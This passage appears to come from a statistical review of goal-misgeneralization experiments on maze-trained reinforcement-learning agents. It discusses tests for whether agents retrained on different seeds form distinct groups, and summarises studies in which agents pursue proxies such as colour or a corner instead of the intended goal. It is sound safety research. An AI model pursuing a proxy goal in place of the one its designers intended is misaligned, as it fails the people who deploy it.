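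Another common tool is the likelihood-ratio test, which doubles the difference in log-likelihood between a simpler model and a more complex one that contains it. When the simpler model is true, this number ordinarily follows a chi-squared distribution, but not when the test is used to decide how many groups there are. The chi-squared result holds only when there is one true set of values and the likelihood curves away from it in every direction. If there is really only one group, many sets of values in the two-group model describe it equally well. The second group can have a share of zero, and then its p could be anything, or both groups can have the same p, and then the shares could be anything. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) explains that in many such cases the test statistic instead behaves like the maximum of a random curve, because the fit searches every possible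 position of the second group for a chance improvement.

A milder version of the problem affects the test for any spread in the logit-normal model. A variance can't be negative, so s² = 0 is at the edge of the allowed range. In the standard case with many independent agents, the test statistic is zero half the time and follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom the other half. The 5% threshold is then 2.7 instead of the usual 3.8.

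For the number of groups, the standard remedy is to simulate the null distribution, a procedure that *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) traces to McLachlan in 1987. *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) sets out the steps:

1. Fit k groups and k + 1 groups to the real counts, and record the likelihood-ratio statistic.
2. Generate a new dataset of the same size from the fitted k-group model.
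3. Fit both models to the new dataset and record its statistic.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics at least as large as the real one.

According to the overview, the simulation may not approximate the true distribution well. *Testing for Homogeneity in Mixture Models* (2013) later proved that the simulation gives the right large-sample thresholds for testing one group against a general mixture.

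However, rejecting a single group only shows again that the agents differ. Two groups will fit better than one even when the real population is graded, and three may fit better still. The null hypothesis should therefore be a graded population. A team can simulate counts from its fitted beta-binomial, fit both models to each simulated dataset, and see how often the two-group model fits better by as much as it did with the real mice. It should then repeat the test with counts simulated from the fitted two-group model. If both models could easily have produced the observed difference, the question remains open. If neither could, both shapes are probably wrong.

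The free-form maximum likelihood estimate that Vinayak and colleagues analysed is a useful benchmark because no other f can give the counts a higher likelihood. If the beta-binomial's log-likelihood is within a unit or two of that maximum, no arrangement of groups can fit the counts much better.

### The dip test

All these comparisons depend on the assumed shapes. Hartigan's dip test avoids them by asking only whether a distribution has more than one peak. Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, introduced it, and Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, describe how it works. Applied to success rates, it has four steps:

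1. Plot the cumulative curve, which shows for every rate r the share of agents that scored r or less.
2. Find the single-peaked distribution whose cumulative curve stays closest to it. Such a curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it, so the algorithm builds candidates from the highest upward-bending curve that fits under the data and the lowest downward-bending curve that fits over them.
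3. Measure the largest vertical distance between the data and this closest curve. That distance is the dip.
4. Generate many samples of the same size from a uniform distribution and calculate their dips. The p-value is the share that are at least as large as the real one.

If 40% of agents had nearly the same rate and the other 60% were all close to a different rate, the dip would be about 0.2, which is half the smaller group's share. For 100 agents, the 5% significance threshold is roughly 0.05.

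The dip test uses the uniform distribution as its null because it is a borderline case, so flat that a sample from it can easily show a second peak by chance. The standard table of thresholds came from about a million uniform samples of each size, according to MIT's *Comments on the Unadjusted Dip Test Quantile Table* (2012). The uniform null makes the test cautious, since most single-peaked populations are far from flat. Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal (2018), in *multimode*, call it extremely conservative. Di Martino and colleagues worry about the opposite problem in very large samples, where tiny irregularities become significant. To make datasets of different sizes easier to compare, they subtract the dip's average under the null from the observed dip, then divide by its standard deviation under the null.

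Success rates cause a more serious problem, because ten episodes allow only eleven possible rates. The cumulative curve climbs in large steps, but the curve of a single-peaked distribution can jump only at its peak, so it must miss all the other steps by at least half their height. If all the mice have p = 0.59, about 25% score six out of ten, 21% score five and 21% score seven. The dip is about 0.10 even though the mice are identical, and the standard test will wrongly indicate more than one peak.

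Rao's spacing test, which checks whether directions are evenly spread around a circle, has a similar fault. *Circular statistics meets practical limitations* shows that rounding the data produces many false positives, and recommends comparing the data with simulated data rounded in the same way. For the mice, a team should simulate from a single-peaked distribution fitted to their counts, with the same number of episodes for each mouse. Simulating mice whose p is uniform isn't enough, because each score then has a probability of only 9% and the steps are too small. A team could instead add a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05 to each rate. This smooths out the steps, and the test then checks whether the histogram of counts has more than one peak.

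When every agent has the same number of episodes, chance can't turn one peak in f into two peaks in the expected counts. The difference in probability between neighbouring counts is proportional to a weighted average of the slope of f, and the weights shift toward higher values as the count rises. If the slope changes from positive to negative only once, so do these differences. This guarantee fails when some agents have far fewer episodes than others, as with the flies that made too few turns.

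However, chance can hide real peaks. If half of 100 mice have p = 0.4 and half have p = 0.8, about 13 should score four out of ten, 10 should score six, and 16 should score eight. Chance fluctuations of three or four mice at each score would easily hide the dip at six.

Groups can also overlap so much that their combined distribution has only one peak. If two equally common groups each follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, they form two peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart. *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* tested this with 31,000 simulated points, and the dip test typically became significant only when the means were about 2.4 standard deviations apart.

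Tests for groups and tests for peaks can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *critband*, compared them on simulated data with known groups. BIC correctly selected two groups in all seven two-group cases. A test for peaks, which measures how much smoothing is needed to leave only one peak, gave a p-value of 0.25 when the groups were barely separated. But BIC was used to compare mixtures of bell curves, and the data did come from such a mixture. When that assumption is false, BIC can favor groups that don't exist. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), which studies whether animals' ornaments come in distinct sizes, warns that two or more bell curves will generally get a better BIC than one when fitted to a single skewed group.

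Testing more agents helps, but the number needed rises steeply as the groups get closer together. *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (Jamieson, Haas and Recht, 2016) gives a bound on the number of samples needed to tell one bell curve from a mixture of two. When the groups are already close, halving the distance between them multiplies the bound by four if their positions and shares are known in advance, and by 16 if they are unknown, as they are for newly trained agents.

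### How temperature creates two peaks

Even a perfect measurement of every agent's p might not settle the matter, because the number of peaks depends on how preferences turn into choices. In a standard model of choice, an agent places some value on each option and usually, but not always, takes the one it values more. Let Δ be the value of the cheese minus the value of the corner. The agent goes for the cheese with probability

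p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)).

T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is (not the overdispersion statistic). The log-odds of p are Δ/T, so at a high temperature p stays near 0.5 whatever the values. As the temperature falls, even a small difference in value almost determines the choice.

Suppose Δ follows a single bell curve across mice, centred on zero, with no groups of any kind. The log-odds then follow a bell curve too, with variance s² equal to the variance of Δ divided by T². Converting log-odds z into probabilities gives the density

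f(p) = exp[−z²/(2s²)] / [s√(2π) p(1 − p)].

The factor 1/[p(1 − p)] appears because converting log-odds to probabilities compresses the scale, most of all near its ends. Log-odds from 0 to 1 cover probabilities from 0.50 to 0.73, but log-odds from 3 to 4 cover only 0.95 to 0.98, so agents with strong preferences cluster near 0 and 1.

To find the peaks, take the logarithm of f and differentiate with respect to z. The slope is 2p − 1 − z/s², and 2p − 1 equals tanh(z/2), so f levels off wherever

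tanh(z/2) = z/s².

Both sides of the equation equal zero at z = 0, where p = 0.5. The left side has slope ½ there and then flattens out, while the right side is a straight line with slope 1/s². If s² is at most 2, the line is at least as steep as the curve at z = 0 and they meet nowhere else, so there is one peak, at p = 0.5. If s² is above 2, the line is less steep than the curve at z = 0 and crosses it once more on each side of zero, so p = 0.5 becomes a trough with a peak on either side.

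The table shows a single population of mice, in which Δ has a standard deviation of 1, at four temperatures.

| Temperature | Variance of log-odds | Peaks in p | Agents with p between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | one, at 0.5 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 4 | two, at 0.02 and 0.98 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 16 | two, almost at 0 and 1 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 100 | two, almost at 0 and 1 | 17% |

The values the mice place on cheese and corners are the same in every row. At a temperature of 1 the mice look like a graded population, and at 0.1 they look like good mice and bad mice. At 0.5 there are two peaks, even though nearly three quarters of the mice have no strong preference.

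When the bell curve is centred on m instead of zero, two peaks need a variance above 2 and also a centre that is not too far from zero:

|m| < s²√(1 − 2/s²) − 2 artanh√(1 − 2/s²).

When the variance is 4, the limit is about 1.07, so the distribution has two peaks only if the median agent's p is between 0.26 and 0.74.

The beta distribution shows the same effect. On the log-odds scale its density is proportional to pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ, which always has exactly one peak. The U-shaped population in the ten-episode example therefore has two peaks when plotted by probability but only one when plotted by log-odds.

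We can estimate only the ratio Δ/T from choices, so a population with large differences in value and a high temperature looks the same as one with small differences and a low temperature. In the limit of zero temperature, every p is 0 or 1 and the mice have fixed preferences, even if Δ varies smoothly from mouse to mouse and many mice are almost indifferent. Such results fit two kinds of mouse and a graded spread equally well, however many episodes the team runs.

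For a mouse that makes many moves, T can differ from the temperature at which its operator samples each move. Variation between mazes can also have the same effect as temperature. Suppose a mouse always pursues the goal it values more, but its value difference in each maze is Δ plus an amount that depends on the maze. If these maze effects follow a logistic distribution, p follows exactly the formula above, with the scale of the maze effects in place of T. Testing the same mice on a narrower pool of similar mazes lowers this effective temperature and can turn one peak into two.

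### Evidence for real groups

Two peaks in p are therefore weak evidence for two kinds of agent, but two groups that remain separate in log-odds are stronger evidence. Groups at p = 0.05 and p = 0.95 lie at log-odds of −2.9 and 2.9, with no agents between them. A single bell curve is densest in the middle, so it can leave few agents there only if it is extremely wide. To leave just 7% of agents between p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, a bell curve centred on zero needs a standard deviation of about 10, and about 65% of agents then have p below 0.01 or above 0.99. The strongest sign of two groups is a lack of agents with middling p when most of the others still make occasional exceptions.

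Seeing such a gap takes more than ten episodes per agent. A mouse that reaches the cheese every time has infinite observed log-odds. A common fix is to add half an episode to each outcome, but this still puts perfect scores 1.2 units above scores of nine out of ten, so the observed values have a gap there whatever the population looks like. For an agent that reaches the cheese with probability p, the standard error of the log-odds after n episodes is about 1/√[np(1 − p)]. When p = 0.95, that is 1.5 with ten episodes and 0.46 with 100. When p = 0.99, reaching 0.46 takes about 500 episodes.

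If an operator can directly control the temperature of the choice, T, raising it provides a sharper test. Doubling T halves every agent's log-odds. In a graded population, a log-odds variance of 4 would drop to 1, and the two peaks in the distribution of choice probabilities would merge into one. Two groups with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 would move to about 0.19 and 0.81 and remain distinct.

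A second measurement can also help if it comes from different episodes. For example, a team might record how readily each mouse turns back when the cheese moves behind it. A correlation between this and p across all the mice would not favour groups, because a graded preference would also produce one. The team would learn more by comparing the mice that usually reach the cheese with one another. If there are two uniform kinds of mouse, the ones with slightly higher scores were just luckier and should turn back no more readily than the rest. If the preference is graded, they should turn back more readily. Groups that vary internally could also produce this pattern, so finding it would not rule groups out, but its absence in a large and precise experiment would be evidence for groups.

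## Maze agents retrained hundreds of times

In 2022, alongside the cheese maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so that position gave no clue to the goal. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, where it had to follow either colour or shape. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 episodes, not counting those where the only route to the gem led through the red line. If the designers wanted it to collect lines, it was pursuing colour as a proxy.

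The 89% average is fairly precise, with a standard error of about three percentage points. But Langosco and colleagues report only this one rate, not one for each training seed, though they say the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several seeds. If all 102 episodes came from one agent, the 89% describes only that agent. If they came from nine agents, each might have chosen the gem with probability 0.89, or eight might always have chosen the gem and the ninth always the line. A few seeds could also agree even if a minority of retrained agents behaved differently. If 5% of retrained agents had no preference, a sample of five would include none of them 77% of the time.

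Ramanauskas and Şimşek later found another problem. The software shrank each image from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent received it, which erased the line in about half the mazes and the gem in about a fifth. Suppose the line and gem vanished independently, and the agent went to the visible object when it could see only one and reached each equally often when it could see neither. An agent with no preference would then reach the gem 65% of the time, and one that always preferred the gem would reach it 85% of the time. The 89% still suggests a strong preference for the gem, but the other 11% may be mazes where the agent could not see it.

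Many researchers pool results in this way, training a few agents and reporting one aggregate of their scores, according to *Let's Play Again* (2019). *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that such an average can mislead. In its example, most agents get a return of about −450 and some get −250, but the mean is about −425. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained eight agents per setting in their cheese-in-the-corner maze and plotted the mean return with a band of one standard error. Multiplying that error by √8 gives the standard deviation between agents, but the plot doesn't show the shape of the distribution.

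### One hundred agents that differ only in seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first used the original code and saw agents from several seeds head for the gem. They then simplified the maze to train many more agents. Every maze was 5 × 5 squares, and they redrew the lines and gems in pure colours that stayed visible in the shrunken image. They also removed dead ends, so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Touching either object ended the test episode. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which reduced the time to train 100 agents from 4,000 hours to about 67.

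They trained 100 agents for 10 million steps each to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Each agent then ran the same 1,000 mazes, none of which had appeared in training. With 1,000 episodes per agent, the standard error of each agent's rate is at most 1.6 percentage points. Any oddity in the mazes can bias the average but is unlikely to make identical agents look different, because every agent ran the same ones.

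### Separating preference from capability

An agent that can't navigate the maze will reach each object about equally often, so it will score about 50%, the same as a skilled agent with no preference. To tell the two apart, Ramanauskas and Şimşek plotted each agent's preference against its mean episode length. A trained agent takes about four steps to reach an object in this maze, while one that moves at random takes about 96.

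Partial loss of skill is harder to spot from the preference score alone. Suppose an agent would choose the gem 80% of the time but is lost in 30% of mazes, where it wanders into either object at random. Its rate for the gem falls to 71%, which looks like a weaker preference. Its mean episode length, however, rises to about 32 steps. A population of agents with identical preferences but different skills would thus produce a graded spread of rates, and the plot would show it as a slope, with rates closer to 50% among the slower agents. (Mean length is an imperfect measure. An agent that solves most mazes in four steps and gets stuck in the rest can average 200, though Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this.)

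Retraining can produce large differences in skill. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports that agents' success rates in evaluation ranged from about 26% to 67% across seeds, despite identical settings and similar performance in training. No proxy competed with the goal in that evaluation. A tester who recorded only how often each agent reached the intended goal could mistake these differences in skill for differences in preference.

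Other maze studies separate the two in different ways. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored their agents on a reward for reaching the corner, which they never used in training. Agents with low cheese scores did well on it. Brown and Young treat "reached neither object" as a third option alongside the two objects, so each object's score reflects both how it compares with other objects and how likely the agent is to pursue it at all.

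### Why 80% counts as a full preference

Even a skilled agent with a firm goal sometimes touches the wrong object on its way. To measure how often, Ramanauskas and Şimşek put an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object before reaching the line about 20% of the time, so they count reaching an object first 80% of the time as a full preference. Such accidents are common because the maze is small. A four-step route crosses three other squares, out of at most 25. Langosco and colleagues had used a similar baseline in their coin game, measuring how often an agent collected an invisible coin by accident.

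These accidents compress the scale. If an agent heads for the line in a share r of episodes, and steps on the other object first in 20% of them whichever way it is heading, its observed rate for the line is

p = 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.6r.

An observed rate of 74% then means that the agent headed for the line 90% of the time, and 65% means 75% of the time. Differences between agents shrink to 0.6 of their true size, so the variance shrinks to 0.36 of its true value. The table shows the effect on three populations of 100 agents with 1,000 episodes each, using the statistics for repeated tests introduced earlier.

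| How often agents head for the line | Observed rates | ρ | Chance that two results agree | Typical value of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent half the time | all near 50% | 0 | 50% | 99 |
| Spread evenly from never to always | 20% to 80% | 0.12 | 56% | about 12,000 |
| Half the agents always, half never | 20% or 80% | 0.36 | 68% | about 36,000 |

Without accidents, two results from one agent in the last row would always agree, and ρ would be 1. In this maze, an agent that reaches the line once and the gem once may still have a fixed goal. Anyone who ignored accidents would conclude from ρ = 0.36 that most of the variation lay within agents, when all of that variation came from their routes.

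The 80% figure is approximate because it comes from one agent, and others may take routes that cross more or fewer squares. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents on a red line and then offered them a red line and a blue or green one, some chose red more than 80% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek interpret this as avoidance, perhaps because the agents perceived the other line as a wall. An agent that steers around the unwanted object reaches it by accident less often, so its rate of choosing red can approach 100%.

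### Red, green and blue lines

In the first test, the 100 agents chose between a red line and a yellow gem. Most remained skilled and strongly preferred the gem, as in the 2022 experiment. Several others were just as skilled but chose the line and the gem about equally often.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then gave the same agents a green line instead of the red one. Many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem, and most kept their skills. Agent-3016 (the number is its training seed) went for the green line and Agent-3472 for the yellow gem, both with full capability. The same procedure had produced both agents, but only the first would have satisfied a designer who wanted agents to collect lines. With a blue line, the agents preferred the gem and some became less capable.

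Changing the colour of the line had a larger effect than it should have if agents differed only in how much they valued shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how the agents receive colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow shows up in the red and green grids but not in the blue one, so an agent can earn full reward by learning to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both.

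An agent that uses only the green channel would not see a red line, so it would go for the yellow gem and appear to follow colour. But in that channel, a pure green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training. Offered a green line and a yellow gem, the agent would see both and pick the familiar line, so it would appear to follow shape. An agent that uses only the red channel should instead choose the red line over the gem and the gem over the green line.

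This account predicts that some agents will prefer the red line to the gem, but the red-line test didn't show the same range of behaviour as the green-line test. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the mazes' textured backgrounds caused the difference. The backgrounds' colours are unevenly distributed across the three colour channels, which can make an object harder to see in one of them. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. Grey backgrounds also removed the difference, though more agents lost capability.

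They then offered the black-background agents a red line and a green line, which differ only in channel. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels. If the channel explanation is right, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. A linear regression supported this, with the first preference accounting for 56% of the variance in the second.

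Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger relationship. The agents' rates varied so widely that sampling error can't explain much of the remaining 44%. Some of it may come from fitting a straight line to rates that accidents keep mostly between 20% and 80%. But some agents do seem to use something besides colour. Agent-8894 preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that detected only green would have chosen the gem over the red line, so this one may have learned the line's shape as well.

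Another result fits the explanation less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the goal showed up only in the red channel. They expected all the agents to learn to pursue the line, but when they tested them with a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half pursued each. They don't explain the split, and a choice of channel can't account for it because both objects are equally bright in the red channel. Some agents might have avoided the yellow line because yellow also contains green, and some agents trained on red lines seemed to steer away from green ones. Testing the agents with only a yellow line would show whether they avoid it.

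The colour tests show that an agent with a high score may not have learned the intended goal, which matters to anyone choosing an agent to deploy. Many of the agents that picked the green line over the gem would seem to have learned that goal. When the line was red, the same agents mostly went for the gem. Their preferences were stable enough to measure to within two points, but only for the pair of objects in the test.

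### Rare agents among 512

To look for unusual behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three colour channels, so there are more ways to learn the task. They tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects, in 1,000 mazes per pair, for a total of about 5.6 million episodes. They recorded each agent's preference and episode length for each pair, then searched the results using clustering, outlier detection and simple sorting.

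Agent-439 was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test. Two agents did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel, the only channel where white and yellow differ. Agent-2875 strongly preferred purple lines but did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

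With 512 agents and 11 tests, some results will look odd by chance, but chance alone should push even the most extreme rate only about six points from its true value. That is too little to turn indifference into a strong preference, so Agent-439 is a real exception. Agent-6406 probably isn't one, because although it slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, all these rates were within five points of even. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the cycle almost certainly a statistical artefact.

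One case in 512 is weak evidence of how common such agents are. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 20,000 to one in 92. An experiment with 100 agents would most likely have produced none like Agent-439, and an experiment with eight would almost certainly have produced none.

### Do the agents form groups?

The agents clearly differ. If all 100 were equally likely to make a given choice, nearly all their rates would fall within about four percentage points of the average. But in the green-line test, changing only the seed led some capable agents to prefer the line and others the gem, a gap far too wide for sampling error to explain.

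The agents also don't all have fixed preferences. An agent that scores 50% in 1,000 episodes is very unlikely to have a true rate below 45% or above 55%. An agent that always aimed for the same option would score near 20% or 80%, because it would sometimes reach the other by accident. The several capable agents with even scores in the red-line test therefore had a middling probability of choosing either option. Many more agents had weak preferences between red and green lines, although some loss of capability among those that preferred red makes that result harder to interpret.

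It is still unclear whether the rest form separate groups. Ramanauskas and Şimşek show their results as scatter plots and report no formal test for two groups. They used their clustering tools to find unusual agents. The channel explanation doesn't settle this question either. Agents might fall into distinct groups that use red, green or both, but a network can also weight the two channels in any proportion, which would produce a continuous range.

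Ramanauskas and Şimşek have released their trained agents, data and code, so others could run the tests for groups. They would have to include only agents that kept their skills, and build the accidents into each model. For example, the beta distribution should describe r, the share of episodes in which the agent heads for the line, and the formula above should then convert r to the observed rate. Otherwise, a concentration of observed rates near 20% and 80% could distort the fit.

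Accidents also hide the gap in log-odds between agents that still make occasional exceptions, which is the most useful evidence for groups. An agent that heads for the line 99% of the time should score 79.4%, and one that always does should score 80%. The standard error is 1.3 points, so 1,000 episodes are too few to tell them apart. A tester could avoid this by using only mazes where the shortest route to each object stays clear of the other, or by examining the agent's path instead of the first object it touched.

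An analyst could also use the released data to look only at agents in the black-background population that clearly prefer green lines to red ones, and check whether those with the strongest preference for green are also the most likely to choose the gem over the red line. If the correlation disappears within this subset, uniform groups become more plausible. The published R² covers all the agents together, so it doesn't show whether the correlation holds within the subset.

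### Many recipes with one seed each

Brown and Young (2026) used more agents than Ramanauskas and Şimşek did in their first experiments, but they addressed a different question. They trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in 8 × 8 mazes, some on one goal and others on two goals in sequence, and measured their preferences between 276 pairs of objects. Each agent had its own training history and only one seed, so a difference between two agents could come from either the history or the seed.

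Brown and Young acknowledge that they used a single seed, but argue that the many permutations of colours and shapes serve a similar purpose. This is reasonable for average effects, since a pattern that recurs across dozens of histories is unlikely to come from a few lucky seeds. But the permutations don't show how much agents with the same history would vary. Brown and Young also predict each agent's preferences from its history alone, and compare the errors with those of a model fitted separately to each agent. The seed may explain some of the difference between the two sets of errors, but so may mistakes in the predictive model.

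The study does show that one agent's preferences can follow a consistent order even if the agent sometimes chooses the lower-ranked object. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and used the same logistic model of choice as in the temperature example, with the difference in scores as the difference in value. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. About 90% of the predictions were correct.

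In these agents, shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. Brown and Young attribute this to a known bias of convolutional networks, the standard type of network for images. But the agents in the earlier experiments also used convolutional networks, so the bias can't be the whole explanation. The studies also differed in their network designs, images and training objects. Retraining an agent with one of Brown and Young's recipes on 100 seeds would show how much of the apparent preference for shape comes from the recipe and how much from chance.

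### Agents that choose about evenly

The capable agents that score near 50% are the clearest cases of within-agent variation in these experiments, but some may only look random. An agent that always went to the nearer object would also score about 50%, because both objects are placed at random. Dorn, Alex and Krueger report in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of goals, and that their choice was often inexplicable. The paper suggests that subtle features of the environment may determine which goal an agent pursues.

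An agent that always takes the nearer object should finish sooner than one that picks at random, so episode length gives a slight clue. In a 5 × 5 maze, the difference would be a step or two at most, too small to see on a plot that runs from 0 to 100 steps. Running the same agent through each maze many times would be more informative, because a choice that depended entirely on the maze would be the same every time.

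## Why a single agent changes goal between episodes

In an ordinary test episode, the maze generator places the walls and the cheese at random, and the software then draws each of the mouse's moves at random. If a mouse reaches the cheese in 60 of 100 new mazes, either source of chance could explain why it succeeds in some and not others.

Random differences between mazes can change the mouse's goal only if the mouse responds to the maze's features, perhaps by a fixed rule. Random moves can change the goal even when the maze stays the same.

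### Running the same maze again

The most direct test is to return the mouse to the start of the same maze, let it run again with new random moves, and see whether it reaches the same goal. The arithmetic and the overdispersion test are the same as for repeated tests of each agent, with mazes in place of agents. For a mouse that reaches the cheese in 60% of episodes overall, two runs through the same maze reach the same goal 52% of the time on average if the maze makes no difference, and always if the maze determines the goal. With ten runs of one mouse through each of 100 mazes, T will be about 99 if the goal is chosen by chance and 1,000 if the maze determines it.

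The software has to sample the mouse's moves anew on each run. If it resets its random number generator to the same value before every run, the mouse repeats its route exactly, and a random choice looks like a fixed rule. The maze must also be identical down to the background textures, since the mouse may respond to any of them.

High agreement between reruns of the same maze shows that the maze determines the mouse's choice, but not which feature of the maze matters. The mouse could be responding to a pattern of walls that no tester would think to record. It would then repeat its choices on a rerun, even though nobody could predict what it would choose in a new maze.

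### Taking the most probable move

Making the mouse always take its most probable move removes the other source of chance, so its goal can vary only from maze to maze. However, this test exaggerates weak tendencies. Suppose a mouse meets a single fork, where it turns towards the cheese with probability 0.6 in every maze. It reaches the cheese 60% of the time if it samples its moves, but 100% of the time if it always takes the most probable one. If the probability were 0.6 in half the mazes and 0.4 in the rest, the mouse in this test would always reach the cheese in the first half and never in the rest. It would seem to follow a strict rule, although 96% of the variance in its results with sampled moves would come from chance.

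A mouse without memory can also get stuck without the random moves that would eventually free it. It sees the same image whenever it returns to a square, so it makes the same move and circles until time runs out. A tester should therefore check whether more episodes end at neither goal when random moves are turned off.

For a mouse without memory, a tester who can read the move probabilities does not need to run any episodes. Let h(s) be the probability of reaching the cheese before the corner from square s. It is 1 at the cheese and 0 at the corner, and everywhere else

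h(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) h(sₐ),

where π(a | s) is the probability of move a in square s, and sₐ is the square that the move leads to. Solving these equations together gives h for every square. If we ignore the time limit, its value at the starting square is q(x), the probability that the mouse goes for the cheese in that maze.

For example, suppose the mouse turns towards the cheese at a fork with probability 0.6 and towards the corner otherwise. After one step, it returns to the fork and chooses again 10% of the time on the cheese branch and 20% of the time on the corner branch. Otherwise it carries on to the goal. The probability h of reaching the cheese from the fork satisfies h = 0.6(0.9 + 0.1h) + 0.4(0.2h), so h is about 0.63. This is slightly higher than 0.6 because the mouse is more likely to turn back from the corner branch than from the cheese branch.

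### One network in 5,239 mazes

Mini and colleagues studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right, where the cheese had been during training. Mini and colleagues tried to predict which it would do from features of the maze.

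The researchers ran the network once through each of 10,000 random mazes, sampling its moves. They kept only mazes with a decision square, the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. In mazes without one, the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse doesn't have to choose between them. They also dropped mazes with the cheese in its training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

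Their logistic regression treated the log-odds of reaching the cheese as a weighted sum of maze features. They fitted the weights on 80% of the mazes, predicted the outcome in the other 20%, and repeated this with different splits. After trying eleven features, they settled on three:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
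- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was greater.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess cheese) | 71.4% |
| Cheese to corner only | 77.3% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without steps to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance to cheese | 81.7% |
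| Six distances | 84.1% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most in whether the mouse goes for the cheese. In their earlier write-up, Mini and colleagues describe one maze where the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese and another where it would not make a two-square detour. The cheese in the second maze was closer to the mouse's route but farther from the corner.

The effect of straight-line distance is more surprising, because the mouse can't walk through walls. If the agent weighed the reward against the time needed to collect it, only the number of steps would matter. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby makes the network more likely to pursue it, even though the network sees the whole maze at once.

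When distances tend to rise and fall together, their effects are hard to separate. The earlier regression included a fourth feature, the distance from the decision square to the corner. It seemed to show that the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when that distance was greater, which the team could not explain. In the later analysis, predictions based on that distance alone were no better than always guessing cheese. For each of the three distances the team kept, the effect had the same direction in all 2,000 random splits of the data.

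Editing a maze gives better evidence of cause than the regression does. When Mini and colleagues lengthened the path to the cheese and kept the other two distances fixed, the mouse became far less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Measuring the turn also avoids a weakness of the regression, which predicted whether the mouse reached the cheese. A mouse that samples its moves has more chances to stray on a longer path, so it might reach the cheese less often even if its choice at the decision square stayed the same.

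### The choices that the features miss

The three distances fail to predict 17.6% of outcomes. These failures could all be due to chance, if the maze sets only the probability that the mouse goes for the cheese and its random moves determine whether it does. But the mouse could also follow a strict rule that depends on details the distances don't capture. Mini and colleagues ran each maze only once, so either explanation could account for their results.

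The accuracy of the predictions limits how much of the variance can be due to chance. Even someone who knew q(x) exactly would be wrong in maze x with probability m, the smaller of q(x) and 1 − q(x). Predictions from three distances had an error rate of 0.176, so the average of m can't be much higher than that. The variance due to chance in a maze is m(1 − m). The average of m(1 − m) is never more than its value at the average m, so it is at most about 0.176 × 0.824 = 0.145. The total variance is 0.714 × 0.286 = 0.204, so differences between mazes must account for at least 29% of the variance in the mouse's results.

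If Mini and colleagues ran the same mazes again, the two results for each maze should agree at least 71% of the time, compared with 59% for a mouse that ignored the maze. Agreement near 71% would mean that the distances already capture most of what can be predicted, while a figure near 100% would mean that the mouse follows a rule nobody has fully described.

There is evidence that both chance and unmeasured features contribute. Using six distances instead of three raised the accuracy to 84.1%, so at least some of what three distances left unexplained is predictable. A weighted sum of features would also miss any rule that combines them in a more complicated way. As for chance, the earlier write-up reports that sampling the mouse's moves "adds a lot of noise", which is why the team preferred to plot the move probabilities in every square.

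Some of the missed choices may not be between these two goals. The regression predicts whether the mouse reaches the cheese, and Mini and colleagues note that in some mazes the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. Counting every failure to reach the cheese as pursuit of the corner would therefore overstate how often the mouse pursued that goal.

Dorn and colleagues used an environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others, and their agents often chose between goals inexplicably. They propose "implicit goal conditioning", in which subtle features of the environment act like the missing input. If that is the whole explanation, an agent should nearly always make the same choice when an episode is rerun. But the choices could also be random, and failing to find a feature that predicts them does not distinguish between the two explanations.

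### Changing the goal inside the network

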